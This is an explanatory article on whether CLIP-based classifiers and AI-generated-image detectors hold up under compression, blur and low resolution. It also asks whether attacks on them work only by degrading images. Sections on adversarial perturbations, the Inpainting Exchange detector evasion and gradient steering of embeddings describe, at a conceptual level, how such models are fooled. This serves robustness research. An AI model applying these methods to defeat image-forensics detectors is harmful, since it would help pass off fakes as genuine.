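# Is CLIP robust to image degradation, and do attacks on it merely exploit poor image quality?

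## CLIP, degraded images and the question about attacks

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that together measure how well an image and a piece of text match. OpenAI released it in January 2021. Its image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that works as a direction in space, and its text encoder does the same for a caption. A matching picture and caption should get embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. Developers now also use the image embedding as the basis for image classifiers, detectors of AI-generated pictures, and chat systems that accept images.

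Such systems receive many low-quality images, including screenshots, thumbnails and photographs that a website has compressed several times. They also receive images that someone has deliberately altered to make the systems fail. These problems may not be separate, since an attack that degrades an image might succeed only because of the degradation.

### Training and zero-shot classification

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, the model has to match every image to its caption and every caption to its image. It scores matches by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each training step raises the similarity of the true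 pairs and lowers that of the more than one billion wrong pairs in the batch. The training objective does not refer to object categories or image quality.

Even so, the trained model can sort pictures into categories. The user writes one short text per class, such as "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", and CLIP assigns the image to the class whose text embedding lies closest. With $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $g(t_k)$ for the embedding of the text for class $k$, the predicted class is

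$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_k)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t_k)\rVert}$$

This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. CLIP multiplies the similarities by a scale factor learned in training, then applies a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Radford and colleagues capped the factor at 100. At the cap, a lead of only 0.02 in cosine similarity makes one class about seven times as probable as another. The scaling never changes which class ranks first, so damage to a picture changes its label only if it moves the picture's embedding far enough that a different text becomes the nearest.

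CLIP's accuracy also depends on the wording of the texts. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare class name, so a fair comparison between clean and damaged images has to use the same texts for both.

CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from tests of natural distribution shift, meaning differences between collections of pictures, such as sketches of an object where the usual test has photographs. Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP much more robust to these shifts than ImageNet-trained models of equal accuracy, and Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) also describe it as robust to them in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*. Testing CLIP on heavily compressed copies of the same photographs measures a different kind of robustness.

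### Detectors on top of the embedding

A CLIP-based detector keeps the image encoder and drops the text encoder. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, described the simplest version. They took a large CLIP encoder called ViT-L/14, froze it, and trained one linear layer on its 768 output numbers:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(w\cdot f(x) + b\big)$$

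Here $w$ holds one weight for each of the 768 numbers, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, where a high value means "fake". A variant without a trained layer stores the embeddings of known real and fake images and gives a new image the label of its nearest neighbour.

Ojha and colleagues froze the encoder because earlier detectors, trained to tell real images from one generator's fakes, learned that generator's fingerprint and labelled everything else real. They hoped that features not trained for the task would be less biased, and their detector did do much better on unseen generators. They also wanted an encoder that captures fine detail, where real and generated images mostly differ, and chose ViT-L/14 partly because it divides the image into small patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Compression and blur remove fine detail first, but a dog is still recognisable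 without its finest texture. A detector and a zero-shot classifier may therefore react differently to a degraded image, even when they share an encoder.

Vision-language models use the embedding differently. LLaVA, which Tu and colleagues examined, feeds the output of a frozen CLIP image encoder to a large language model, which answers questions about the picture.

### Compression, blur and resizing

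JPEG is the most common compressed format for photographs. The encoder cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a flat average up to a fine checkerboard. This conversion is reversible apart from rounding error. The loss comes from quantization, where the encoder divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. The decoder then multiplies by the same step size. With a step of 10, a pattern of strength 37 becomes 4 and returns as 40, while a pattern of strength 4 becomes 0 and disappears. Fine patterns are weak in typical photographs, and encoders usually give them larger steps, so fine texture disappears first. When the steps are very large, the borders between blocks become visible.

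Users control JPEG compression through one number, the quality factor, which in common software runs up to 100. A lower number means larger quantization steps. FileFormat.Info explains that the number is an encoder setting, not a measurement of the picture. The JPEG standard leaves the step sizes to the application, so quality 75 in one program may not match quality 75 in another. The same setting can also visibly degrade one photograph and barely change another.

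Gaussian blur replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weight falls with distance $d$ as $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ (sigma), in pixels, sets the width of the blur. A pixel three steps away counts for about 1 per cent as much as the centre when sigma is 1, and about 61 per cent as much when sigma is 3.

Resizing also alters images before they reach CLIP, even when no experimenter intends it as a degradation. CLIP's encoders take images of one fixed size, commonly 224 by 224 pixels, though some versions take 336 or more. The usual preparation scales the shorter side to that length by bicubic interpolation, a smooth way of computing new pixels from old ones, and cuts out the central square. This changes the severity of any earlier damage, so a blur's sigma or a JPEG quality factor means little without the image size. If a photograph 1,024 pixels wide is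 blurred with a sigma of 3 pixels, shrinking it to 224 pixels reduces the sigma to roughly 0.7, and the shrinking alone would have removed much of the detail lost to the blur. If the image is already 224 pixels wide, the blur reaches the encoder at its full sigma of 3. Images of 32 by 32 pixels, a size that some well-known test collections use, are enlarged instead. One JPEG block covers a quarter of such an image's width and grows to 56 pixels, which spans four of ViT-L/14's patches in each direction.

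Researchers who test detectors mostly pick from a short list of settings. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) is typical. It is motivated by the compression, resizing or blur that images often go through before they reach a detector, and it varies one of these at a time, with JPEG qualities from 100 down to 30. The benchmark *DailyBench* (2026) uses JPEG qualities of 90, 75 and 50 and blurs with a sigma of 1, 3 and 5.

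### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of images that get the right label. A detector outputs a score, so its accuracy depends on the threshold above which an image is labelled "fake", such as 0.5. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

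The two can differ completely. For example, there might be four real photographs and four fakes, with a threshold of 0.5 and a degradation that lowers scores by 0.25.

| Case | Scores of real images | Scores of fakes | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.32, 0.37, 0.42, 0.58 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 88% | 0.94 |
| All images degraded | 0.07, 0.12, 0.17, 0.33 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 50% | 0.94 |
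| Only the fakes degraded | 0.32, 0.37, 0.42, 0.58 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 38% | 0.38 |

When all eight images lose 0.25, they all fall below the threshold, so the detector labels everything real and accuracy drops to 50%. Yet the fake still outscores the real image in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, as before, and a new threshold would restore the old accuracy. In the last row, only the fakes lose 0.25, and the ranking collapses too. So it matters a good deal whether an experimenter degraded both groups or only one.

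The gap between accuracy and AUC also appears in real detectors. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, measured an accuracy of 0.556 and an AUC of 0.845 for a CLIP-based detector on the same set of partly AI-edited photographs. The detector flagged only 12 per cent of the edited ones. Its accuracy alone makes it look useless, but its AUC suggests that its scores are usable and its threshold is badly placed.

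### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker computes in order to make a model fail. The attacker adds a pattern $\delta$ to the image $x$ under a limit on every single colour value:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is usually given on the 0 to 255 scale computers use to store colour. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, no value may change by more than 8 steps, which most people would not notice. Within that limit, the attacker can choose the direction of change for each pixel. If the attacker has the model, they can use its gradients to find the direction that increases the error for each pixel. They take a small step in that direction, trim any change that exceeds the bound, and repeat.

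An untargeted attack is meant to cause any wrong answer. Against zero-shot CLIP, it pushes the image embedding away from the text embedding for the correct class. A targeted attack is meant to cause one particular wrong answer, so it pulls the image embedding towards the text embedding for that class. Targeted attacks are generally harder. For a detector with only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

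Epsilon limits how much each pixel can change, but it doesn't measure how bad the picture looks. Blur and JPEG compression have no such limit and can easily change pixels near a sharp edge by more than 8 steps. An adversarial perturbation differs from them in that someone chose its pattern for its effect on a model.

Ordinary degradation can also weaken an attack. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on detectors, found that JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the attack's success rate on CLIP-based detectors from 87–98 per cent to 45–67 per cent. The attack was not designed to survive compression, though it could have been if the optimisation had included compression. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports a similar effect for a different type of detector, which tries to rebuild an image and measures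 the error. Light compression made these detectors slightly better on attacked images, but heavier compression did more harm than good, as it did on unattacked images.

### The disputed argument

Nebioglu and colleagues studied Inpainting Exchange, an attack that adds no computed pattern. Inpainting tools fill a masked part of a photograph with generated content. The common kind sends the whole photograph through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and this leaves faint traces even outside the mask. Inpainting Exchange restores the original pixels outside the mask and keeps the generated content inside. Many detectors that had caught the ordinary edits missed most of the images altered this way.

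To test whether the detectors would fail under any kind of tampering, the researchers gave them images with Gaussian blur at a sigma of 3, with an added spot of light, and with JPEG compression at quality 80. Two commercial detectors kept accuracies of at least 69 and 88 per cent on these images, against about 55 per cent under the exchange. The researchers concluded that their procedure exploits a fundamental weakness, "not mere image degradation".

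The general argument is that if a system still works on blurred and compressed images but fails under an attack, the attack must do more than degrade the image. This is a natural way to reason, and it would apply equally to an adversarial perturbation against a zero-shot classifier and to an edit against a detector.

The argument assumes that CLIP survives blur and compression. *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (Chen, Namboodiri and Padget, 2023) disputes this for compression, with examples in which the same picture gets a different label after being compressed. The paper also gives a plausible reason to expect the opposite, which is that CLIP's 400 million training images came from the internet and must have included a great many JPEG files of every quality, so the model should handle compression well. If the paper is right about a given system, the argument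 fails for that system because its premise is false.

Even where the premise holds, the conclusion may not follow. A blur with a sigma of 3 is one amount of one kind of damage, and the results above don't establish whether it altered the images as much as the attack did, or in a comparable way. If lost image quality doesn't explain an attack's success, the attack might still have worked by removing a processing trace that the system relied on, or by using a pattern fitted to the model.

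## Tests of CLIP's classification on compressed, blurred and low-resolution images

Results from direct tests of CLIP on compressed and blurred images are more mixed than its record on other kinds of unfamiliar images might suggest. The tests disagree partly because their images differ in size, and partly because researchers use "robust" for different measurements.

### The case for robustness

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP encoders from 2021 with ordinary ImageNet-trained models of the same architecture. One pair used ResNet-50, a convolutional network. On standard ImageNet photographs, the ordinary model got 76 per cent right and CLIP got 60. On ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions of the same kinds of object, the ordinary model fell to 35 per cent, while CLIP scored 61. On sketches, the ordinary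 model scored 22 per cent and CLIP 35.

Researchers often express results like these as effective robustness:

$$\rho = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

Here $\beta$ is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy usually reach on the shifted images. A positive $\rho$ means that a model does better on shifted images than its standard accuracy predicts. Every CLIP encoder that Wang and colleagues tested had a positive $\rho$ under natural shifts. Tu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for single visual factors, using 84 zero-shot CLIP models and 127 ImageNet models. CLIP did better than its overall accuracy predicted on six of ten factors, including unusual texture and objects that appear small. It did worse than predicted on unusual poses and partly visible objects.

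The variety of CLIP's web training images is a second reason to expect it to be robust, though this applies more to compression than to other kinds of damage. Chandhok and Tandon (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Foundational models show Robust Visual Perception?*, point out that sketches and cartoons are common online, so CLIP probably saw many in training, while motion blur and sensor noise are less common.

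The most direct support comes from *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), in which Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues tested models in six domains: medical scans, driving, factory inspection, faces, satellite pictures and photographs of food. Their test framework, DeepBench, gives the language model GPT-4o a description of each domain, and GPT-4o picks suitable corruptions from a fixed list. CLIP's ViT-L/14 had lower error on the corrupted images than SigLIP and ALIGN, two image-text models from Google, in all six domains.

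This evidence about degradation is weaker than it looks. The corruptions include Gaussian blur, motion blur and noise, but also rotation, mirror flips and artificial rain, and they do not include JPEG compression. The comparison also used a large CLIP encoder but smaller versions of the other models. Replacing CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder with the smaller ViT-B/16 raised the error score by 22 to 38 per cent in four of the six domains, so size may explain part of CLIP's lead.

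### Three meanings of "robust"

DeepBench also shows how much depends on the score. Write $E_f$ for a model's error rate on clean images, $E_{f,c}$ for its error rate under corruption $c$, and $b$ for a reference model, here CLIP. The mean corruption error is the average over all corruptions of

$$\frac{E_{f,c}}{E_{b,c}}$$

and the relative corruption error is the average of

$$\frac{E_{f,c} - E_f}{E_{b,c} - E_b}$$

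The mean corruption error ratio includes all errors on corrupted images, while the relative corruption error ratio includes only the errors that corruption added. On medical images, SigLIP had a mean corruption error of 3.42, so it made more than three times as many mistakes as CLIP on corrupted images. Its relative corruption error was 0.99, so corruption added about as many errors for SigLIP as for CLIP. CLIP's advantage came from its higher accuracy on clean images, which was 0.97 compared with SigLIP's 0.59. On factory inspection images, corruption added fewer errors for SigLIP than for CLIP. On driving images, both other models changed their labels less often than CLIP did when the images were corrupted.

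A claim that CLIP is robust may therefore mean that it labels most damaged images correctly, that it loses little accuracy when images are damaged, or that it does better than some other model. The second meaning is the relevant one for the argument about attacks, because comparing an attack with a blur requires measuring how much each lowers the same model's performance. CLIP's rank against SigLIP does not show this.

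A drop in accuracy can be measured in percentage points or relative to the model's original accuracy. A model that falls from 80 to 60 per cent and one that falls from 40 to 20 per cent both lose 20 percentage points, but the first keeps three quarters of its accuracy and the second only half.

### Corrupted ImageNet photographs

ImageNet-C, the standard collection for this kind of test, contains ImageNet photographs with 15 types of corruption, each at five severities. Wang and colleagues tested their pairs of models on it and averaged accuracy over the severities. The table gives the results for two of the pairs, in per cent.

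| Model | Clean | JPEG | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | Mean of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-trained | 76.1 | 53.4 | 38.8 | 29.3 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9 | 32.4 | 26.1 | 19.6 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-trained | 84.2 | 69.6 | 54.3 | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 68.4 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 39.5 | 43.9 |

CLIP has lower absolute accuracy than its counterpart in every column. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which was 25 points more accurate than the ordinary model on artistic renditions, is 12 points less accurate on corrupted photographs.

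In all four pairs that Wang and colleagues could form, CLIP lost more points of accuracy than its counterpart to JPEG compression but fewer to defocus blur. With ViT-B/16, CLIP lost 26 points to blur and the ordinary model lost 30. But CLIP kept a smaller share of its accuracy, 61 per cent against 64, so which model looks more robust to blur depends on the measure. CLIP did worse on JPEG compression by both measures, losing 18 points against the ordinary model's 15 and keeping 73 per cent of its accuracy against 83.

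The ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 gets 77.4 per cent on clean images and averages 44.1 on corrupted ones. CLIP's ViT-B/16 has almost the same average on corrupted images, though its clean accuracy is nine points lower. Wang and colleagues describe CLIP's effective robustness under these corruptions as comparable to ordinary models', even though its accuracy is lower. By this measure, CLIP is not especially weak on corrupted images, but it lacks the large advantage it has under natural shifts.

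Better wording of the class texts does not restore the lost accuracy. CLIP's usual set of 80 ImageNet templates already includes "a blurry photo of the {label}" and "a low resolution photo of a {label}". Replacing the hand-written templates with automatically learned ones raised ViT-B/16's average only from 43.9 to 44.2, so the problem lies mainly in the image embedding.

Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP does well on natural shifts partly because it has seen similar pictures. They removed test images that closely resembled pictures in a public collection that formed part of CLIP's training data. Accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs, and rose on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures have artificially altered textures. These results are suggestive, but a test image that resembles many web pictures may just be typical and easy, and removing easy images would also lower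 accuracy.

### Compression of small images

Tests on much smaller images contradict CLIP's reputation most clearly. Chen and colleagues saved the test images of CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which each have ten everyday classes such as ships, birds and trucks, at JPEG qualities of 75, 50 and 25. They then classified the images with all nine encoders that OpenAI released for the original CLIP, using the fixed text "This is an image of a {label}." The table shows four of the nine encoders.

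| Encoder | CIFAR-10, original | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 | STL-10, original | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.714 | 0.546 | 0.469 | 0.356 | 0.948 | 0.814 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.883 | 0.721 | 0.616 | 0.476 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.905 | 0.770 | 0.657 | 0.485 | 0.983 | 0.905 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.954 | 0.860 | 0.774 | 0.613 | 0.992 | 0.959 |

On CIFAR-10, compression at quality 75, a mild setting for a photograph, lowered the best encoder's accuracy by 9 points and ViT-B/32's by 16. At quality 25, ViT-L/14's accuracy fell to 0.613 on CIFAR-10 but only from 0.992 to 0.959 on STL-10. CLIP therefore looks fragile on CIFAR-10 and seems fairly robust on STL-10, although ViT-L/14's error rate on STL-10 rose more than fivefold, from 0.008 to 0.042.

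These scores are precision averaged over the ten classes, not accuracy, and they can understate the harm if compression makes the model give many images the same label. Precision for "cat" is the share of images labelled "cat" that show cats. Suppose a test has 100 cats and 100 dogs, and the model labels every cat correctly but calls half the dogs cats. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, but its precision is 67 per cent for "cat" and 100 per cent for "dog", which averages 83 per cent. Chen and colleagues also used an attribution method to trace the changed predictions to regions of the image.

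### Why image size matters

The two collections differ in size. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and STL-10 images 96, and CLIP's preparation step enlarges both to 224. If $s$ is the shorter side of the original in pixels, a JPEG block and a blur of width $\sigma$ reach the encoder with sizes of

$$\text{block} = 8\cdot\frac{224}{s}, \qquad \sigma' = \sigma\cdot\frac{224}{s}$$

The same settings then produce very different pictures. All sizes in the table are in pixels.

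| Shorter side of original | JPEG blocks across it | Block at the encoder | Blur with sigma 1 | Blur with sigma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 56 | 7 | 21 |
| 96 | 12 | 19 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 224 | 28 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 16 blocks. The patterns inside each block show parts of the object, such as a bird's wings or a truck's cab, so coarse quantization removes some of its shape. In a photograph with a shorter side of 1,000 pixels, the patterns inside a block show texture that mostly disappears anyway when the picture is shrunk to 224 pixels. If compression left only the average colour of each block, the large photograph would still be easy to recognise, as a mosaic with 125 tiles along its shorter side. The STL-10 picture would have 12 tiles along each side and the CIFAR-10 picture 4.

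Blur follows the same rule. When a CIFAR-10 image is enlarged for the encoder, a blur with a sigma of 3 pixels grows to a sigma of 21 pixels, which removes almost all the detail.

The effect of noise also depends on image size. When the preparation step enlarges an image 32 pixels wide, each noisy pixel becomes a blotch about 7 pixels wide. Shrinking a photograph 1,000 pixels wide averages roughly 20 old pixels into each new one, so independent errors partly cancel and the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5.

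Chandhok and Tandon found similar gaps for several kinds of damage. They tested a ViT-B version of CLIP on CIFAR-10 and on PASCAL VOC, a collection of ordinary photographs with 20 classes. Its accuracy on undamaged images was 93.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 94.2 per cent on PASCAL VOC. Motion blur at the second of five severities lowered it to 43.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 but only to 88.3 per cent on PASCAL VOC. Gaussian noise at that severity lowered it to 34.1 and 87.6 per cent. The gap was narrower for snow (71.6 and 81.0 per cent), which covers parts of a scene as well as blurring detail. At the highest severity, noise lowered accuracy to 36.3 per cent even on the larger PASCAL VOC images. The study is small, and Chandhok and Tandon do not state whether they scaled the blur and noise to the size of the images.

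The arithmetic explains the direction of these gaps, but image size may not cause all of them. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain different pictures, and CLIP scores higher on STL-10 before compression, so it may take more compression to change its labels there. A cleaner experiment would save one set of large photographs at several sizes and compress every copy at the same quality.

### Low resolution without compression

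Part of that experiment exists. Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025), in *LR0.FM*, shrank the same test images to 128, 64, 32 and 16 pixels and enlarged them again for the encoder, without compressing them. They did this for 66 encoders from ten families of image-text models, on 15 collections that include satellite pictures, textures, car models and dog and cat breeds. Their basic score is the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps at a width of $n$ pixels:

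$$\gamma_n = \frac{A_n}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Averaged over the 15 collections, the original CLIP encoders kept these shares:

| Encoder | 128 pixels | 64 pixels | 32 pixels | 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93% | 70% | 33% | 10% |
| ViT-B/32 | 97% | 83% | 52% | 19% |
| ViT-B/16 | 96% | 83% | 53% | 21% |
| ViT-L/14 | 97% | 87% | 63% | 26% |

Reducing a photograph to 128 pixels across barely lowers the transformer encoders' accuracy, although it discards about two thirds of the pixels in a 224-pixel image. This is consistent with the mosaic estimate above, in which even the most extreme compression of a large photograph leaves about 125 tiles across. Accuracy falls steeply between 64 and 16 pixels, and CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels across, are in that range even before compression.

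ViT-L/14 scores 0.954 on uncompressed CIFAR-10 images but keeps only 63 per cent of its accuracy at 32 pixels on the 15 collections here, probably because the classes differ. Classifying CIFAR-10 images means telling a frog from a truck, while many of the 15 collections require the exact breed or aircraft model. The text embeddings for two dog breeds are much closer together than those for a frog and a truck, so a smaller shift in the image embedding changes the label. At low resolution, models often confuse such similar classes. EVA-CLIP, a later model of the same type, mistook a vulture for a bald eagle and a bubble for a balloon. On pet breeds at 16 pixels, its first choice was right for 52 per cent of images, but its top five choices included the right breed for 85 per cent. A test with broad classes can therefore miss a change in the embedding that a test with finer classes would detect.

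### When the share kept misleads

Shares behave badly near chance. In one case from Pathak and colleagues, a small image-text model called ALBEF had to tell 100 types of aircraft apart. It got 2.7 per cent right on clean images and 1.0 per cent at 16 pixels, which is what guessing would give. It still "kept" 37 per cent of its accuracy, more than CLIP's best encoder does on average. The researchers correct for this by multiplying the share by

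$$1 - e^{-200\,(A_{\text{clean}} - 1/C)^2}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. For the aircraft example the factor is about 0.06, so the score drops from 37 to 2 per cent.

However, the correction depends only on the clean score. A model that falls from 50 per cent to guessing on a ten-class collection gets a correction factor of almost 1, so it is still credited with keeping 20 per cent of its accuracy. This may explain why ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 score almost the same at 16 pixels, 17 and 18, in the researchers' main summary score, which uses the correction and gives the greatest weight to a ten-class satellite collection. In the simple average in the table above, they score 10 and 26.

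Subtracting chance from both scores avoids the problem:

$$\frac{A_n - 1/C}{A_{\text{clean}} - 1/C}$$

In Chandhok and Tandon's test, CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 19.2 per cent under the strongest motion blur. That is 20 per cent of its accuracy on clean images, but since random guessing would score 10 per cent, CLIP kept only 11 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

### Differences between encoders

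Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested models from 2021. Some later models of similar size handle low resolution much better. At 32 pixels, an EVA-CLIP ViT-B/16 encoder kept 74 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 53 per cent for the original CLIP version. At 16 pixels, it kept 38 per cent, compared with 21. More training data does not guarantee better results. SigLIP, trained on 10 billion image-text pairs, did worse in Pathak and colleagues' comparison than the amount of data would suggest, and models trained on the carefully filtered DataComp-1B collection generally beat those trained on a larger, less filtered one. These results are for low resolution, and a model that handles small images well may not handle JPEG artefacts equally well.

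Within the original CLIP family, larger transformers usually lose less accuracy than smaller ones, and transformers lose less than ResNets. But Tu and colleagues report that convolutional versions of CLIP were more stable than transformers under corruptions that take account of a scene's depth, such as a near focus that blurs the background. Their convolutional models include the newer ConvNeXt design as well as ResNets, so the two findings may not conflict.

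How the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14 compares with the 224-pixel version depends on the test and the measure. The 336-pixel version did slightly worse on compressed images in Chen and colleagues' test and on small images in Pathak and colleagues' test. Pathak and colleagues attribute their result to the greater enlargement the images needed. Koddenbrock and colleagues found that the 336-pixel version had a lower mean corruption error in all six domains, but it was also more accurate on clean images in five of them. Its relative corruption error, which excludes mistakes made on clean images, was higher than the 224-pixel version's in three domains.

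### Attempts to repair the loss

Adding sharp detail to a low-resolution image can make EVA-CLIP less accurate. Pathak and colleagues ran 16-pixel images through super-resolution networks, which invent plausible fine detail, before giving them to the model. Average accuracy fell from 25.0 per cent to between 8.8 and 20.9 per cent. The networks often failed to rebuild such tiny pictures, so the test doesn't show that improving image quality lowers accuracy.

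In another repair, which worked better, the researchers left the model's weights unchanged and trained a small set of extra inputs for each layer, so that the embedding of a shrunken image would match that of the original. For MetaCLIP, another CLIP-type model, average accuracy rose from 23.4 to 30.2 per cent at 16 pixels but fell by 1.5 points at full resolution. Because the shrunken images contained no more information than before, some of the original loss must have come from the model's unfamiliarity with low-resolution images.

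Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, tried to remove the effect of noise from the embedding itself. They worked with small trained classifiers on top of frozen encoders, so their results do not measure zero-shot accuracy. For SigLIP, most of their methods found a direction in the embedding space that separated images with shot noise, the grain typical of low light, from clean ones essentially perfectly. They then deleted that direction from the embeddings of noisy images and measured how much of the lost accuracy remained lost:

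$$\frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{repaired}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{noisy}}}$$

A value of 0 means full recovery and 1 means no recovery. In the main comparison, the best method scored 0.93 for shot noise and 0.81 for glass blur, which resembles the view through frosted glass. Noise in an image is clearly detectable in SigLIP's embedding, but removing that signal restores very little of the accuracy.

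## What compression and blur do to CLIP's embeddings

Degrading an image affects CLIP's measured accuracy only if it changes the predicted label. Researchers can also measure the damage directly by comparing CLIP's embeddings of the image before and after degradation.

### How far the embedding moves

*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) makes this comparison for paintings, using the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14. Asperti shrank each painting, enlarged it again to 336 pixels, and measured the cosine similarity between its embeddings before and after. One collection contains AI-generated paintings in historical styles, and the other contains paintings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. The distances in the table follow from the mean cosines, since unit vectors with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart.

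| Size after shrinking | Cosine, AI paintings | Cosine, human paintings | Distance, AI | Distance, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168 pixels | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 112 pixels | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 48 pixels | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 24 pixels | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Asperti reports qualitatively similar results for Gaussian blur but gives no figures. Removing all colour lowered the cosine similarity to about 0.90, moving the embedding slightly further than halving the resolution did.

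The study has no comparable result for JPEG. Asperti saved the images again as PNG files, but PNG compression is lossless, so CLIP received the same pixels both times and the cosine similarity between the embeddings was 1. Asperti concluded that compression differences do not explain why CLIP's embeddings of human and AI paintings separate, but any JPEG traces already in the paintings' files would have survived the test.

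Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025), in *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, compared nine kinds of change on 13,312 web images. Noise moved the embeddings of a ViT-B/32 encoder furthest, and blur was among the next most harmful. This ranking depends heavily on the settings. The noise had a standard deviation of at least 0.44 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which nearly obliterates a picture, while the blur spanned only 3 to 7 pixels.

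### Why a high similarity does not guarantee the label

A cosine of 0.93 sounds reassuring, but a much smaller movement can change a label. Suppose CLIP assigns an image with embedding $z$ to class $a$, and class $b$ comes second. The lead of $a$ is the gap

$$m = z\cdot t_a - z\cdot t_b$$

where $t_a$ and $t_b$ are the two text embeddings and all vectors have length one. If damage moves the image embedding by $d$, the gap becomes $m + d\cdot(t_a - t_b)$. The most harmful $d$ points in the direction from $t_a$ to $t_b$ and reduces the gap by $\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert t_a - t_b\rVert$. Class $b$ therefore cannot overtake $a$ as long as

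$$\lVert d\rVert < \frac{m}{\lVert t_a - t_b\rVert}$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the same formula to find the nearest decision boundary of a linear classifier. With more than two classes, the safe distance is the smallest value the formula gives across all the rivals of $a$. The rival with the smallest value is not always the class with the second-highest score.

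Two text embeddings with a cosine of 0.8 are $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.632, apart. If the gap is 0.03, the safe distance is $0.03/0.632 \approx 0.047$, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.999 between the old and new image embeddings. The prediction may still look secure, because with CLIP's scale factor at 100, a gap of 0.03 makes the first class about 20 times as probable as the second.

Asperti's mildest shrinking moved embeddings by 0.37, about eight times this safe distance. Yet in Pathak and colleagues' tests, ViT-L/14 kept 97 per cent of its accuracy on images shrunk to 128 pixels. The two results are compatible because the bound describes the worst possible direction. In 768 dimensions, a movement in a random direction is nearly at right angles to the line between any two texts. A random movement of 0.37 typically changes the gap by about

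$$\frac{0.37\times 0.632}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.008$$

A lead of 0.03 would usually survive that. This is only a rough guide, because real degradation does not move embeddings at random, and a classifier with a thousand classes has 999 rivals that might overtake the leading class. But it shows how much an attacker gains by choosing the direction, since a movement of just over 0.047 is enough to overturn that lead if the attacker can steer the embedding straight towards the rival text.

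Asperti's other experiment suggests that such steering takes very little visible change. Asperti used CLIP's gradients to alter AI-generated paintings so that their embeddings moved along the collection's main direction of variation. In the four cases with published figures, no colour value changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paintings looked almost the same. Their embeddings moved by 0.21 to 0.47 in a two-dimensional projection. The full movement cannot be shorter than its projection, so the largest shift lowered the embedding's cosine similarity to the original to 0.89 or less. That is at least most of the drop caused by shrinking a painting to 112 pixels.

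A nearly invisible perturbation and a plain loss of detail can thus produce the same cosine. The cosine does not determine whether the label changes, so an attack and a blur that move the embedding equally far may still do very different amounts of harm.

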